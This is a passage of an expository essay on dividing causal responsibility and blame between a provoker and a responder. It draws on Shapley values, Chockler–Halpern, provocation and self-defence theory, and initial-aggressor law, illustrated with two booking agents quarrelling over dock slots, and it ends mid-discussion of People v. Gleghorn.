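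People can also incite others by failing to act. Baier and colleagues describe an accident with three victims and four bystanders who arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first helps and the others do not, so two victims die. If nobody's choice depended on anyone else's, the last three bystanders share the causal responsibility equally. But if the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third could have brought about both missing rescues. The third then bears 2/3 of the responsibility, and the second and fourth bear 1/6 each.

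### The shares at the dock

B bears all the strategic responsibility for the idle dock. At step 4, B could have guaranteed that the dock stayed open by leaving the booking system alone. A could never have guaranteed this, because B could have locked the system even if A had made no bookings or cancellations.

Causal responsibility depends on B's strategy. The table gives the shares for three versions of B, any of which could have produced the same log.

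| What B was disposed to do | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the system only if A cancelled its bookings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lock the system if A booked anything at all | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lock the system whatever A did | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, A could have kept the dock open by accepting the loss of two bookings, but in the last row nothing A did would have kept it open. A provoker's causal share therefore depends on what the provoked party would have done without the provocation, which no log of events records.

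The middle row makes it hard to read these shares as fault. A could have kept the dock open only by booking nothing, which is a lot to ask of a firm with goods to deliver, yet its share is no smaller than in the first row. This is because causal responsibility requires only that some alternative would have worked, however demanding, and ignores what the rules allow. A checker could limit A's alternatives to reasonable ones, such as booking half the slots. A's share in the middle row would then be zero, but deciding what is reasonable would reopen the argument over baselines.

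Strategic responsibility has a similar weakness. If A had made no bookings, B could not have cancelled any. A therefore shares strategic responsibility with B for the loss of 20 at step 2, just as a shopkeeper would share responsibility for a robbery because he could have stocked nothing. A alone is strategically responsible for the loss of 40 at step 3, because it could have held back and B could not have stopped it. So asking only about the final outcome favours the party that did not move last.

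A checker can apply the same averaging to the money lost, which totals 260. Suppose B would have locked the system whatever A did, but would have cancelled nothing if A had booked only half the free slots. A could then have avoided the two rounds of cancellations, which cost 60, by booking half. B could have avoided all 260 by behaving well throughout. If A joins first, it accounts for 60 and B for 200. If B joins first, it accounts for all 260 and A for nothing. The averages are 30 for A and 230 for B.

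Courts already have to divide damages in cases where the harm one party does depends on what an earlier party did. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) report in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to such cases in 2016 and found that the results fit some earlier rulings well.

### What would B have done?

Because B is a program, the dock's owner could investigate its strategy by repeatedly rerunning it from the same starting point, with a smaller booking by A, and counting how often it cancels. But the owner could know how often B cancels without knowing what it would have done on this occasion.

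Suppose A booked everything, B cancelled, and A's forecast was exactly right. The forecast was that in 100 such weeks, B would cancel in 60 after a full booking and in 10 after a half booking. The chance that B would have cancelled anyway if A had booked half is one in six if those 10 weeks are all among the 60, but zero if they are all among the other 40. The forecast fits both cases. To settle on one in six, a checker has to assume that whenever a small provocation would make B cancel, a large one would too.

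Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explain the general problem for agents that act repeatedly and see only part of their surroundings. Several causal models can match all the probabilities but imply different things about what would have happened in a particular run. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose one class of models for their experiments, and acknowledge that such a choice can greatly affect claims about causes.

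Chance is also a problem for causal shares. Baier and colleagues count an alternative strategy only if it is certain to avoid the outcome, given the others' strategies. If B had even a 1% chance of locking the system however A behaved, A's share of the idle dock would drop from half to nothing. Methods that blame a provoker for how far it shifted the other side's disposition, covered in the next section, avoid this sudden drop.

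Even a checker who knows every strategy can go wrong by holding the wrong fact fixed. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin, who wants the bodyguard to look good, sees this and adds poison he would otherwise have left out. The man survives. If the checker holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the man dies, so under the Halpern–Pearl definitions the antidote is a cause of his survival. But without the antidote there would have been no poison. Under Baier and colleagues' account, neither the bodyguard nor the assassin is causally responsible by himself. A checker makes the same mistake in a quarrel by removing a provocation but keeping the retaliation it prompted.

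To measure how often this sort of error occurs, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game called Goofspiel. They proposed a condition meant to account for how each agent's acts depend on what came before. In most runs of a version with 12 actions in total, Halpern's modified definition violated the condition for at least two actions, and the plain but-for test did so for at least three. When they corrected for this and one other problem, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method of attribution. These figures come from one card game and assume that the new condition is right, but they suggest that the problem also arises outside odd stories about assassins.

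### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The Shapley value splits a fixed total, while Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures how close an act came to being decisive. If an act is a cause, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has degree 1.

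These numbers add up to 11/6 in one election and 6 in the other, so they are not shares. Shapley shares of causal responsibility would be 1/11 each in the first election and 1/6 each in the second. In the original quarrel at the dock, each of the four steps is a but-for cause and so has degree 1, which doesn't help a checker divide the blame. In the tied version, each lock command has degree 1/2, because it would make a difference only if the other command were removed.

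Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given its beliefs before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10. Blame can also be measured against the beliefs the agent should have held. A doctor who kills a patient with a drug, unaware of its well-documented side effects, has no blame given what he believed, but a great deal given what he should have known.

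### Blame in groups

Measures of individual blame can assign almost none to anyone in a group that causes harm. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman is nearly certain that 10 others will overfish, so he does too, and the fish die out. Each correctly believed that his own restraint would have changed almost nothing, so his blameworthiness is close to zero, although the group plainly caused the fish to die out.

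Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group. They ask how much less likely the outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, and how much that would have cost:

group blame = (reduction in the chance of the outcome) × (N − extra cost) / N

Here N is a number that sets how heavily cost weighs against effect. The group's blame is the highest value that any feasible form of coordination gives. Suppose N is 100 and a system of fines would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 95% to 15%, at an extra cost of 20. The drop in probability is 0.8, and the cost factor is 1 − 20/100, also 0.8, so this option gives a group blame of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the fishermen cannot coordinate because they have no common language, the cost is extremely high and the blame is close to zero.

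They then divide the group's blame by Shapley value, and justify this with three axioms. The shares must add up to the group's blame. Renaming the agents must not change anyone's share. And if an agent contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one case as in another, the agent's share in the first case must be at least as large as in the second. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

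In their worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone wants passed, but five members vote no. One of the five believes that each of the other members had a 60% chance of voting yes, that pressure from colleagues could have raised those chances, and that switching her vote would have cost her 2,000. Given her beliefs, the group's blame is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073. A member with the same beliefs who could have switched at a cost of 500 gets 0.120. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022, presumably because she too could have pressured her colleagues.

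The method covers only cases where each agent acts once, so it does not apply directly to the dock. Friedenberg and Halpern leave sequences of actions to future work. The fishermen example is still a useful warning for larger quarrels. If 20 firms shared the dock and each grabbed slots because it expected the others to, a checker examining them one at a time might find almost nobody to blame.

### Causes as strategies

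The Halpern–Pearl approach identifies the facts an outcome depended on, while game theorists look for who could have prevented it. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, count a group as blamable for something if it happened and the group had a strategy to prevent it. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect the two approaches. They turn a causal model into a game in which agents choose the values of some variables, while the rest, such as an obstacle on the road, belong to the environment. They show that a group's actions are an actual cause of an outcome, in Halpern's modified sense, if and only if the group had a strategy in that game to avoid the outcome, provided that everyone else acts according to the causal model. The earlier result by Baier and colleagues covered only but-for causes.

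In their example, a human driver and an automatic assistant control a car together. There is an obstacle ahead and the driver is distracted, but a detection system signals the assistant, which brakes. Switching off either the detector or the assistant would have led to a collision, so each is a but-for cause of the car's safety. This result depends on the equation for the driver, which assumes that a distracted driver keeps going. If the driver would have looked up in time, neither device would have made the difference.

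The proviso about everyone else therefore matters as much here as at the dock. The theorem shows that a checker can switch between causes and strategies without changing the answer, but must still specify how the other parties are disposed to act.

### The cost of computing an answer

Computer scientists compare methods by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. A *polynomial-time* method stays manageable as problems grow, at least in principle. Problems in the class *NP* have solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time, but nobody knows how to solve the hardest of them in polynomial time. *#P* is the corresponding class for counting solutions, and Σ₂ᵖ is the next level above NP.

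| Question | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is this group responsible, in any of the three senses? | Polynomial time | Baier and colleagues |
| Does this party have a share above zero? | In NP | Baier and colleagues |
| How large is its share? | In #P | Baier and colleagues |
| Is this act a cause, under the original Halpern–Pearl definition? | NP-complete if every variable has two values, Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general | Chockler and Halpern, citing Eiter and Lukasiewicz |
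| What is its degree of responsibility? | A small number of questions, growing with the logarithm of the problem's size, to a solver for the row above | Chockler and Halpern |

An "-complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. Halpern designed his modified definition partly to reduce the difficulty, and it does, though Baier and colleagues still place the problem in a class harder than NP.

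The favourable results for games measure the work relative to the size of the game tree, which can be enormous. A quarrel with 30 turns and two options at each turn has over a billion endpoints. The Shapley value adds more work, since ten parties can join in more than 3.6 million orders. For the fishermen, even writing down the model is difficult. Friedenberg and Halpern concede that describing every way people might coordinate could be impossible, so they assign a cost directly to each possible result of coordination.

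None of this matters much at the dock, where two parties can join in only two orders and the tree can be drawn by hand. In a small quarrel, the hard part is finding out what B would have done.

### Does causation come in degrees?

Philosophers disagree about whether these fractions measure degrees of causation or only degrees of responsibility and blame. Halpern holds that responsibility and blame come in degrees but causation is all or nothing, and reports that every other definition of causation he knows of also treats it as all or nothing. Braham and van Hees maintain that causation itself comes in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025), which raises the question about its own five authors, lists several other philosophers who have made the same claim.

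The argument is mainly about whether one cause can contribute more than another to a single event. There is less disagreement that general kinds of causes can have larger or smaller effects, since researchers can measure how much a certain meal raises blood sugar across many people. About single events, people do say that one guest did more than another to make a party fun, and a theory that cannot make sense of such remarks seems to leave something out. But if a system needs two commands before it locks, it is hard to see what could make one command more of a cause than the other, or what it would mean to call each half a cause.

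The competing formulas give the sceptics some support, because if there were a plain fact about how much each party caused, we would expect more agreement on how to measure it. For the three guards before anyone moves, the Shapley value gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, while the ordinary Penrose–Banzhaf index gives 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. A measure in the style of Chockler and Halpern, based only on the smallest responsible group each guard belongs to, gives all three 1/2. Halpern himself calls the 1/(k + 1) formula naive and considers several replacements. In one of his examples, two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes both back the winner. The smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 0, 1/2 or 3/8, depending on whether the voters can split their blocks and on how he counts the possible changes.

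Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that its axioms single it out, but one of those axioms, that shares must add up to the group's total, is open to challenge. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that collective responsibility does not always divide among members. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a definite portion of it.

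A dock owner who has to recover 200 for the idle day can accept Cooper's point about causes and still need shares that add up to 200. The law sometimes imposes joint and several liability, which lets an injured party collect the whole sum from any one of the wrongdoers. That wrongdoer must then try to recover part of it from the others. The shares matter at that stage, and they could reflect each party's fault or ability to prevent the harm even if causation has no degrees.

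## Deciding whether the provoker answers for the response

A's full booking caused no loss until B responded to it. A's firm lost 20 because B canceled two bookings that B could have left alone. To decide whether A answers for any of that loss, a checker has to know whether a person can be responsible for a loss that results from someone else's choice.

### Choices that cut the causal chain

Hart and Honoré thought that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, as long as the second intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. In *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Du Bois-Pedain (2021) describes how the House of Lords endorsed the principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*. A drug user had injected himself and died, and the court held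 that the man who supplied the drug had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision.

Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychological experiments support Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice. If so, the principle matches how most people think about causes. But a checker needs a better reason to adopt the principle, because most people also rate a skater as more of a cause when he breaks a rule about the colour of his shirt.

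Even a court that accepts the principle might not excuse A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later act breaks the chain of causation in Anglo-American law only if the later actor is a responsible agent, acts voluntarily and without coercion, and is highly culpable, which usually means intending the harm. The actor must also have a motive that the first party did not supply, but a provoker generally does supply the motive. B cancelled because A had left it nothing to book, so B's choice was hardly independent of A.

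Du Bois-Pedain argues that the formula doesn't fit the decided cases. When a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage, courts hold the suspect responsible for the death, although the officer fired deliberately. In *Field*, a man secretly drugged his victim for months to make him think he was losing his mind, then plied him with whisky in the hope of killing him. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal accepted that his decision was uninformed because he did not know that the man wanted him dead.

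Du Bois-Pedain prefers a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought one person could cause another's voluntary act and compared this to pulling a trigger. If A sets B off with a slight, commonplace stimulus, B's own character explains most of the response, and the act is B's. If the stimulus is so strong that B does something B would otherwise almost certainly have resisted, the act is A's as well. But the fact that B is easily provoked doesn't excuse A if A knew about this weakness and exploited it.

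In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her former lover, intending to disfigure him. He endured months of treatment and asked for euthanasia only after doctors had ruled out any improvement. Du Bois-Pedain considers this a clear case of a hard trigger and concludes that his decision to die did not break the chain of causation. The jury had to decide whether his suicide was reasonably foreseeable, and it did not convict the woman of murder.

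### If choices do not cut the chain

The legal philosopher Michael Moore (2007), in *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability*, rejects the principle altogether. He lists it among the "bad reasons" for denying that an accomplice causes what the main offender does. He holds that someone who gives another person a reason to act is one of the causes of the act.

Moore then has to explain why a person who sets up a crime often seems less responsible than the one who commits it. According to *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (Beebee, 2013), part of his answer is that causation weakens as it passes through more events. Someone who lures a victim into an alley is further from the death than the person who shoots, and so is less of a cause of it.

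Beebee objects that nobody can count the events. A wedding contains readings, hymns and vows, each of which contains smaller events, with no obvious place to stop dividing. The same problem arises at the dock, where the log has no entry between step 1 and step 2, but B's program may have run millions of instructions in between.

She adds that no rate of weakening would fit the decisions legal systems already make. In one of Moore's examples, a streetcar driver speeds early in a journey and so reaches a spot just as a tree falls there and injures a passenger. Moore thinks the speeding is too remote to be a legal cause. Yet a New Zealand statute lets Maori claim for the continuing effects of government policies dating back to 1840. If Moore is right that choices do not break the causal chain, A may still be to blame, but a checker needs another way to measure how much A contributed.

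### Foreseeing a wrong and aiming at it

Duff (2007), in *Is Accomplice Liability Superfluous?*, replies that accomplices' state of mind still matters even if Moore is right about what they cause. He argues that foreseeing another person's wrongdoing differs in kind from aiming at it. A doctor who prescribes contraceptives to an underage patient may foresee that this will make unlawful sex easier. She can answer that her business is the patient's health, and that it isn't her job to weigh what the patient does afterwards. Someone who acts to encourage the offence can't say this, because they have made the offence their business.

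Moore denies that people may ignore whatever they merely foresee. He says nobody has a right to send a jogger across Central Park at night for a packet of cigarettes and disregard the danger. The two examples may be compatible, because the doctor has a good reason for what she does and a role that limits what she should consider, while the smoker has a trivial reason and no such role.

A resembles the doctor if it needed all six slots for deliveries. It looks more like the smoker if it needed three and took the rest as a precaution. If it booked everything in the hope that B would break a rule and lose access to the dock, it intended the cancellation, and under Duff's distinction it can't disclaim responsibility for B's conduct. These three cases look the same in the log, so a checker would have to look at A's instructions and at how many deliveries its firm had to make.

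Du Bois-Pedain explains why a person's aim should matter so much. Courts generally hold people responsible only for foreseeable results, because an unforeseeable result gives people no reason to hold back. Someone trying to bring about a forbidden result already has a reason to hold back, so it is fair to hold them responsible even if the result comes about in a surprising way.

### A provoker who may not fight back

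Ferzan mainly asks what the provoker may do once attacked. In one of her cases, a white supremacist shouts racist abuse at the funeral of a Black civil rights leader. Enraged mourners rush at him, and he draws a concealed gun and kills several of them. The mourners are wrong to attack him, because his words did not threaten them. Yet several jurisdictions would deny him a self-defence plea, and most people would probably agree.

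This is why Ferzan treats provokers separately from initial aggressors. Someone who throws the first punch loses the right to self-defence because the victim may hit back, but the mourners had no right to attack the supremacist. *Nonviolent Protesters and Provocations to Violence* (Kaplan, 2022) quotes Ferzan's remark that "sometimes, there are just two wrongdoers". The supremacist still loses the right to self-defence, but through a different kind of *forfeiture*, or loss of a right through one's own conduct.

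Her rule applies only to a provoker who is aware of the risk. She imagines Ed, who sleeps with a woman without knowing, or having any reason to know, that she is married. The woman's husband finds them together and shoots him. Ed's conduct provoked the husband, but Ed is not a provocateur because he was unaware of the risk. Even a provocateur loses the right to self-defense only against the person provoked, and only against the degree of force the provocateur foresaw.

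Ferzan also discusses Iago, who taunts Othello with false claims that Desdemona is unfaithful. Iago has put Desdemona in danger rather than himself, so he ought to stop Othello if he can, even by force. The rule against provokers using force on those they provoke therefore applies only to force they use to protect themselves.

### Objections to losing the whole defence

Kaplan asks whom the mourners would wrong by attacking the provoker. If the provoker has no complaint, it is hard to say that the attack wrongs him, and the claim that it wrongs only the public seems implausible. Ferzan could answer that the provoker keeps his right not to be attacked and loses only the right to enforce it. But she also writes that he forfeits his moral complaint, which makes that answer harder to give.

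The legal theorist Larry Alexander, whose view Kaplan largely shares, judges the two acts separately. The provoker is culpable for the provocation and may deserve punishment for it, but he may still defend himself against the attack. Alexander argues that a bystander who knew the whole story could rightly protect the provoker, because the attacker is more culpable. If a bystander may use force for that reason, so may the provoker. On this view, the supremacist could shoot if the mourners threatened his life and he had no less harmful way to stop them. Many people will find this hard to accept, even if he goes to prison afterwards for provoking the mourners.

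In a 2019 reply to Ferzan, the philosopher Hecht agrees that provokers should lose some of their right to defend themselves but objects to how Ferzan limits the loss. Ferzan limits it to the force that the provoker foresaw, so it depends on the provoker's predictions rather than on how bad the provocation was. Suppose one person makes a mild joke about a man's mother, knowing that he might kill over it. Another person delivers a vicious insult and expects a shove. Both then face a deadly attack. Under Ferzan's limit, the joker may not resist, while the insulter may resist any force beyond a shove.

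Hecht also points out that a provoker can end up worse off than an aggressor. Somebody who throws a punch and is met with deadly force may defend against it, because deadly force is out of proportion to a punch. But somebody who provokes deadly force with words alone may not defend against it if they foresaw it. This seems backwards, since throwing a punch is usually the worse wrong.

A defender of Ferzan might reply that people often have to bear risks they knowingly took. Under tort law, a person who accepts the risks of a rollercoaster ride generally cannot sue if one of them occurs. Hecht answers with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example of a motorcyclist who crashes while riding without a helmet. The motorcyclist took a foolish risk, but passers-by who could easily save him still may not leave him to die. Refraining from an attack is usually at least as easy as rescuing somebody.

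### Losing rights in proportion to one's contribution

Hecht's alternative applies the same principle to aggressors and provokers. People forfeit rights to the extent that they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, whether they pose it themselves or help bring it about.

In the main example, Ben becomes violent when drunk. A friend who knows this keeps filling his glass, and Ben threatens to break the leg of an innocent woman, Anna. If Anna can protect herself only by using the friend as a shield, it seems permissible to expose him to some harm, because he helped create the danger. Hecht thinks the same applies to Iago, and that a provoker who becomes the target has contributed to a threat in the same way. However, nobody may attack such a provoker, because the attack would be the threat itself, not a way to avert it.

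On this account, the supremacist keeps a right to defend himself by less harmful means but may not kill. Hecht and Ferzan therefore both condemn the shooting, though Ferzan's rule would also forbid less harmful resistance if the supremacist had foreseen a deadly attack. Hecht adds that the mourners' attack wrongs the supremacist less than it would wrong an innocent person.

Other philosophers compare the two sides and let the less responsible one defend itself. Farrell (2013), in *What Should We Say about Contrived ‘Self-Defense’ Defenses?*, starts from the idea that when someone's wrongful conduct forces a choice about who will suffer harm, the harm should fall on that person. He finds it unclear who that is in a contrived fight, because the provoker looks responsible at first but the attacker made the final choice. According to Hecht, Farrell settles on the attacker but insists that the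 provoker take great care not to use more force than necessary. Kai Draper, in *War and Individual Rights* (2015), instead weighs the severity of the provocation against the seriousness of the threat. If a severe provocation draws only a minor response, the provoker may have no right to resist it.

Hecht objects that these comparisons treat a provoker with 49% of the responsibility like an innocent victim and make a party with 51% bear all of the harm. Hecht later uses a comparison too, because some harms cannot be split. Under it, a provoker may use force only if the wrong this prevents is greater than the wrong it does, after allowing for the rights each side has already forfeited.

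To see how far these views differ, suppose the dock's rules let an agent freeze the other's access for an hour to stop a forbidden cancellation, and that A had no good reason to take every slot.

| View | May A freeze B's access? |
|---|---|
| Ferzan | No, because A foresaw the cancellation and ran the risk |
| Alexander | Yes, but A answers separately for the provocation |
| Hecht | Perhaps, but A must accept tighter limits than an innocent firm would |
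| Farrell | Yes, if A does no more than it needs to |
| Draper | Only if B is more responsible, which depends on how serious the provocation was |

Rules that restore a provoker's rights after a withdrawal or an excessive response, which the next section covers, could change some of these answers.

### Measuring the shift in disposition

Applying Hecht's account requires a measure of how much the provoker contributed. Hecht adapts one from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who compares how likely a person was to do something before and after someone else influenced them. Suppose a woman would never give away her wallet, but the threat of a slap makes her 20% likely to hand it over. If she does, the person who threatened her is responsible for 20% of the outcome and she is responsible for the other 80%. If a much more serious threat raises the chance to 90%, the shares are 90% and 10%. Vallentyne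 attributed the increase in likelihood to bad luck, but Hecht attributes it to whoever made the threat.

If p₀ is the chance of the response before the provocation and p₁ the chance afterwards, the shares are:

- provoker: p₁ − p₀
- responder's own choice: 1 − p₁
- responder's prior disposition: p₀

At step 2 of the dock quarrel, A's full booking made the chance of a cancellation 60%, compared with 10% for a half booking. A therefore gets 50 points, B's own choice gets 40, and B's prior disposition gets the remaining 10. Their shares of the loss of 20 are 10, 8 and 2. In a person, the disposition might reflect a bad upbringing or a bad night's sleep. B is a program, so the firm that chose and configured it could reasonably bear the 10 points for disposition, which would split the loss evenly between the two firms.

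These shares depend on the baseline. If the baseline is booking nothing, which carried no risk, A gets 60 points, B's choice gets 40 and B's prior disposition gets none. But small changes in the probabilities change the shares only slightly, so the measure avoids the sudden drop that affects causal shares.

If a full booking would provoke B whenever a half booking would, the probability that A's full booking made the difference is five in six. Hecht's measure gives A a lower share, 50 points, because it assigns 40 points to B's choice.

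The points are also not yet shares of blame. The woman who hands over her wallet is not at fault for losing it, although her choice partly caused the loss. Hecht assumes that the provoker acted culpably and without justification. If A did not, A is not to blame for its 50 points.

### The problem of the quick-tempered responder

The measure gives strange results when B's temper varies. The table compares the B that A forecast with three other versions.

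| B's temperament | Chance of cancelling after a half booking | After a full booking | A's share | B's choice | B's prior disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0% | 10% | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| As A forecast | 10% | 60% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Touchy | 10% | 95% | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Hostile to everyone | 90% | 95% | 5 | 5 | 90 |

The quicker B is to anger, the less its choice counts. Holding B's firm responsible for B's prior disposition solves this problem for the hostile version of B, whose firm then bears 95 points, but not for the touchy version, whose firm bears only 15. A firm could therefore reduce its liability by making its agent easy to provoke, and other firms would have to take care not to provoke it.

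Hecht expects provocation usually to have a modest effect, more like the threatened slap than the grave threat, because provoked people keep some control over what they do. Hecht also says that a provoker can never bear full responsibility, since the respondent can still choose. This reasoning is weaker when the respondent is software. If a program always cancels when it finds no free slots, and never otherwise, a lack of free slots raises its chance of cancelling from 0% to 100%, so the formula assigns A all the responsibility.

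Feinberg's trigger test gives the opposite result. If a lawful booking is enough to set B off, B is easily triggered, and the cancellation is mostly B's own doing. This fits the usual view that people should control their tempers. But Feinberg also thought that the more expectable a reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain, and du Bois-Pedain takes this to include reactions that the first party expected because of special knowledge. A had forecast a 60% chance that B would cancel, so it expected B's reaction.

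A checker could avoid rewarding bad temper by measuring how much A's act would shift an ordinary booking agent, rather than B. If a full booking would raise an ordinary agent's chance of cancelling from 0% to 10%, A would get 10 points however touchy B was. The checker could make an exception when A set out to exploit B's temper, as the man in *Field* exploited a weakness he had helped to create. Someone would still have to define an ordinary agent, which might be difficult when few firms use such agents. The dock's owner could at least run several other agents from the same starting point and count how many cancel.

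### When provoking is justified

If every foreseen attack counted against the person attacked, bullies could stop others from doing whatever they disliked. In Kaplan's example, a bully threatens to beat a student if she comes to school the next day. She can foresee the beating, and going to school makes it more likely, but she is within her rights to go. Her decision may be unwise, but it does not make her answerable for the bully's violence.

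Ferzan, too, holds that only an unjustified risk leads to forfeiture. As Kaplan reads her, a risk can be unjustified because the act itself is impermissible, because it threatens disproportionate harm, or because the person has no authority to create it. Her example of lacking authority is the film *Death Wish*, in which Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim on the streets of New York to kill the criminals who attack him. He has a right to walk there at night, but by setting himself up to tempt and punish wrongdoers, he takes over the state's job.

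Police sometimes tempt people into crime, which is called *entrapment* when they do it unfairly or beyond certain limits. *Entrapment Through the Lens of the Actio Libera in Causa* (2013) compares entrapment with provoking an attack in order to claim self-defence. Kaplan uses the same comparison to separate fair methods from unfair ones. An officer who poses as a drug dealer gives buyers an opportunity they were already looking for, whereas an officer who offers a large sum to somebody poor or mentally ill creates a new reason to commit a crime the person might never have considered.

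Kaplan's main subject is nonviolent protest. In 1930, police brutally beat the marchers whom Gandhi had organised at Dharasana, and the publicity helped turn world opinion against British rule in India. Michael Gross, in *The Ethics of Insurgency*, calls a protest a provocation whenever it draws a violent response, even one that nobody intended. Kaplan accepts that such a protest may provoke the police in the sense that they feel provoked, but denies that this makes the marchers provocateurs.

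The risk is justified only if the injustice the marchers oppose is serious enough to warrant it, the likely benefits outweigh the likely harm to innocent people, and the marchers know the risks and agree to take them. If these conditions hold, Kaplan argues, the marchers resemble the officer who poses as a dealer, because they give the police a choice. The police could give way, wait, or arrest people with proportionate force, and if they beat the marchers instead, they reveal something about the regime. This can be true even when the marchers intend the violent response. Kaplan answers Ferzan's worry about private citizens doing the state's work by noting that it applies only where the state functions well, which a colonial government may not do.

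If the risk is not justified, the protesters are partly culpable, but Kaplan thinks they may still publicise a disproportionate response. Those who throw rocks, however, pose a threat themselves, so the police may use force to stop them, but only if it is proportionate.

A's booking is harder to judge than the student's decision, because A had the middle option of booking half the slots. If A's firm had six deliveries, that option would have left three of them without a slot, and B's temper was a poor reason to give them up. If it had only three deliveries, booking the other three slots gained it little and raised the risk by 50 points. An arbitrator would probably call the full booking justified in the first case but not in the second, even though the shift in B's disposition is the same in both.

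### A formal test for provocation

*Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) defines a kind of provocation mathematically. The graph model describes a conflict as a set of states, the moves each party can make between them, and each party's preferences among them. In one common version, a state is *stable* for a party if, whenever a move would benefit that party, the others could respond in a way that leaves it no better off than before. Kato adds actions that leave the state unchanged but alter what other parties believe, such as announcements, military exercises and leaks.

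An action by party k is *provocation-enabling* against party i at state s if it meets two conditions:

1. Party i judged s to be stable before the action but no longer does afterwards.
2. At least one of the moves from s that i now sees as an improvement leads to a state that k prefers to s.

Suppose B would like to cancel two of A's bookings but holds off because A could cancel four of B's in return. A third firm, C, is waiting for slots to come free. C leaks a message to B suggesting that A can no longer cancel anything. If B now thinks it can cancel safely, C's leak was provocation-enabling, because C would welcome the free slots. It doesn't matter whether the leak was true or whether B cancels.

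How B handles conflicting evidence does matter. If B already had evidence that A could retaliate, the leak leaves it with evidence on both sides. If B treats a disputed threat as real, it would still hold off, and the leak would have no effect. If B treats a disputed threat as empty, it would stop regarding the situation as stable. Kato proves that a party that counts any evidence for a possibility as enough cannot be provoked by doubts about its opponents' powers or intentions. Only evidence about its own options can provoke it.

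A's full booking does not meet the definition, because it changed the bookings themselves and not merely B's beliefs, and A did not want its slots cancelled. Kato's test covers instigators who would welcome the response, such as Iago. It does not cover people who knowingly run a risk they would rather avoid, though Ferzan's account does. Kato's test also takes no account of justification, so a truthful warning can meet it as easily as a lie.

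## Judging retaliation as a fight escalates

Both agents retaliated after the cancellation, however much A was to blame for provoking it, so a checker needs a way to tell justified retaliation from a new wrong. Criminal courts have developed rules for this in cases about brawls and killings, where the person who attacked first sometimes gains a right to self-defence.

### Who is the aggressor now?

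People may use force to defend themselves against an unlawful attack that is under way or about to begin. Every American state limits this right for an *initial aggressor*, the person who wrongfully started the fight, but most state statutes do not define the term. The details vary, but a court can usually work through four questions.

1. Who first used or threatened unlawful force? This may not be the person who landed the first blow, because someone who faces an imminent attack may strike first.
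2. Was the response necessary and proportionate? It was necessary if nothing milder would have stopped the attack, and proportionate if the harm it did was not excessive compared with the harm it prevented.
3. Did the initial aggressor withdraw and say so? An aggressor who stops fighting and makes this clear usually regains the right to self-defence, and an opponent who keeps attacking becomes the aggressor.
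4. Did the opponent jump from minor to deadly force? In some states, an aggressor who used only minor force may then defend himself without withdrawing first.

The court has to ask the same questions about each stage of the fight, because an answer that was right for the first punch may be wrong for a punch thrown a minute later.

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly copied, permits deadly force only when people believe they need it to prevent death, serious injury, kidnapping or rape (section 3.04(2)(b)). Even then, they may not use it if they provoked the attack in the same encounter in order to cause death or serious injury, or if they know they could avoid the need for it in complete safety, for example by retreating. People do not have to retreat from their own homes unless they were the initial aggressors.

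The Code's drafters illustrated the result with a fist fight. One man attacks another, who pins him to the floor and starts battering his head against it. The attacker breaks free and, afraid that he will die if he goes down again, uses a knife. Under the Code, the victim may pin the attacker but may not batter him once he is helpless. Because the battering is unlawful, the attacker may defend himself with the knife if he has no safe way to retreat, though he is still guilty of the original assault.

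### People v. Gleghorn

Stone (1987), in *People v. Gleghorn*, applied California's version of these rules to a fight between Kelsey Gleghorn and Michael Fairall, who rented a garage from Gleghorn's housemate, Melody Downes. After a quarrel over a stereo, Fairall smashed the windows of Downes's car, slashed its tyres and wrecked her bedroom. At three o'clock one morning, Gleghorn went to the garage, where Fairall was sleeping on a mattress in the rafters. Gleghorn said he had come to kill Fairall, beat the rafters with a stick and set fire to some of Fairall's clothes.

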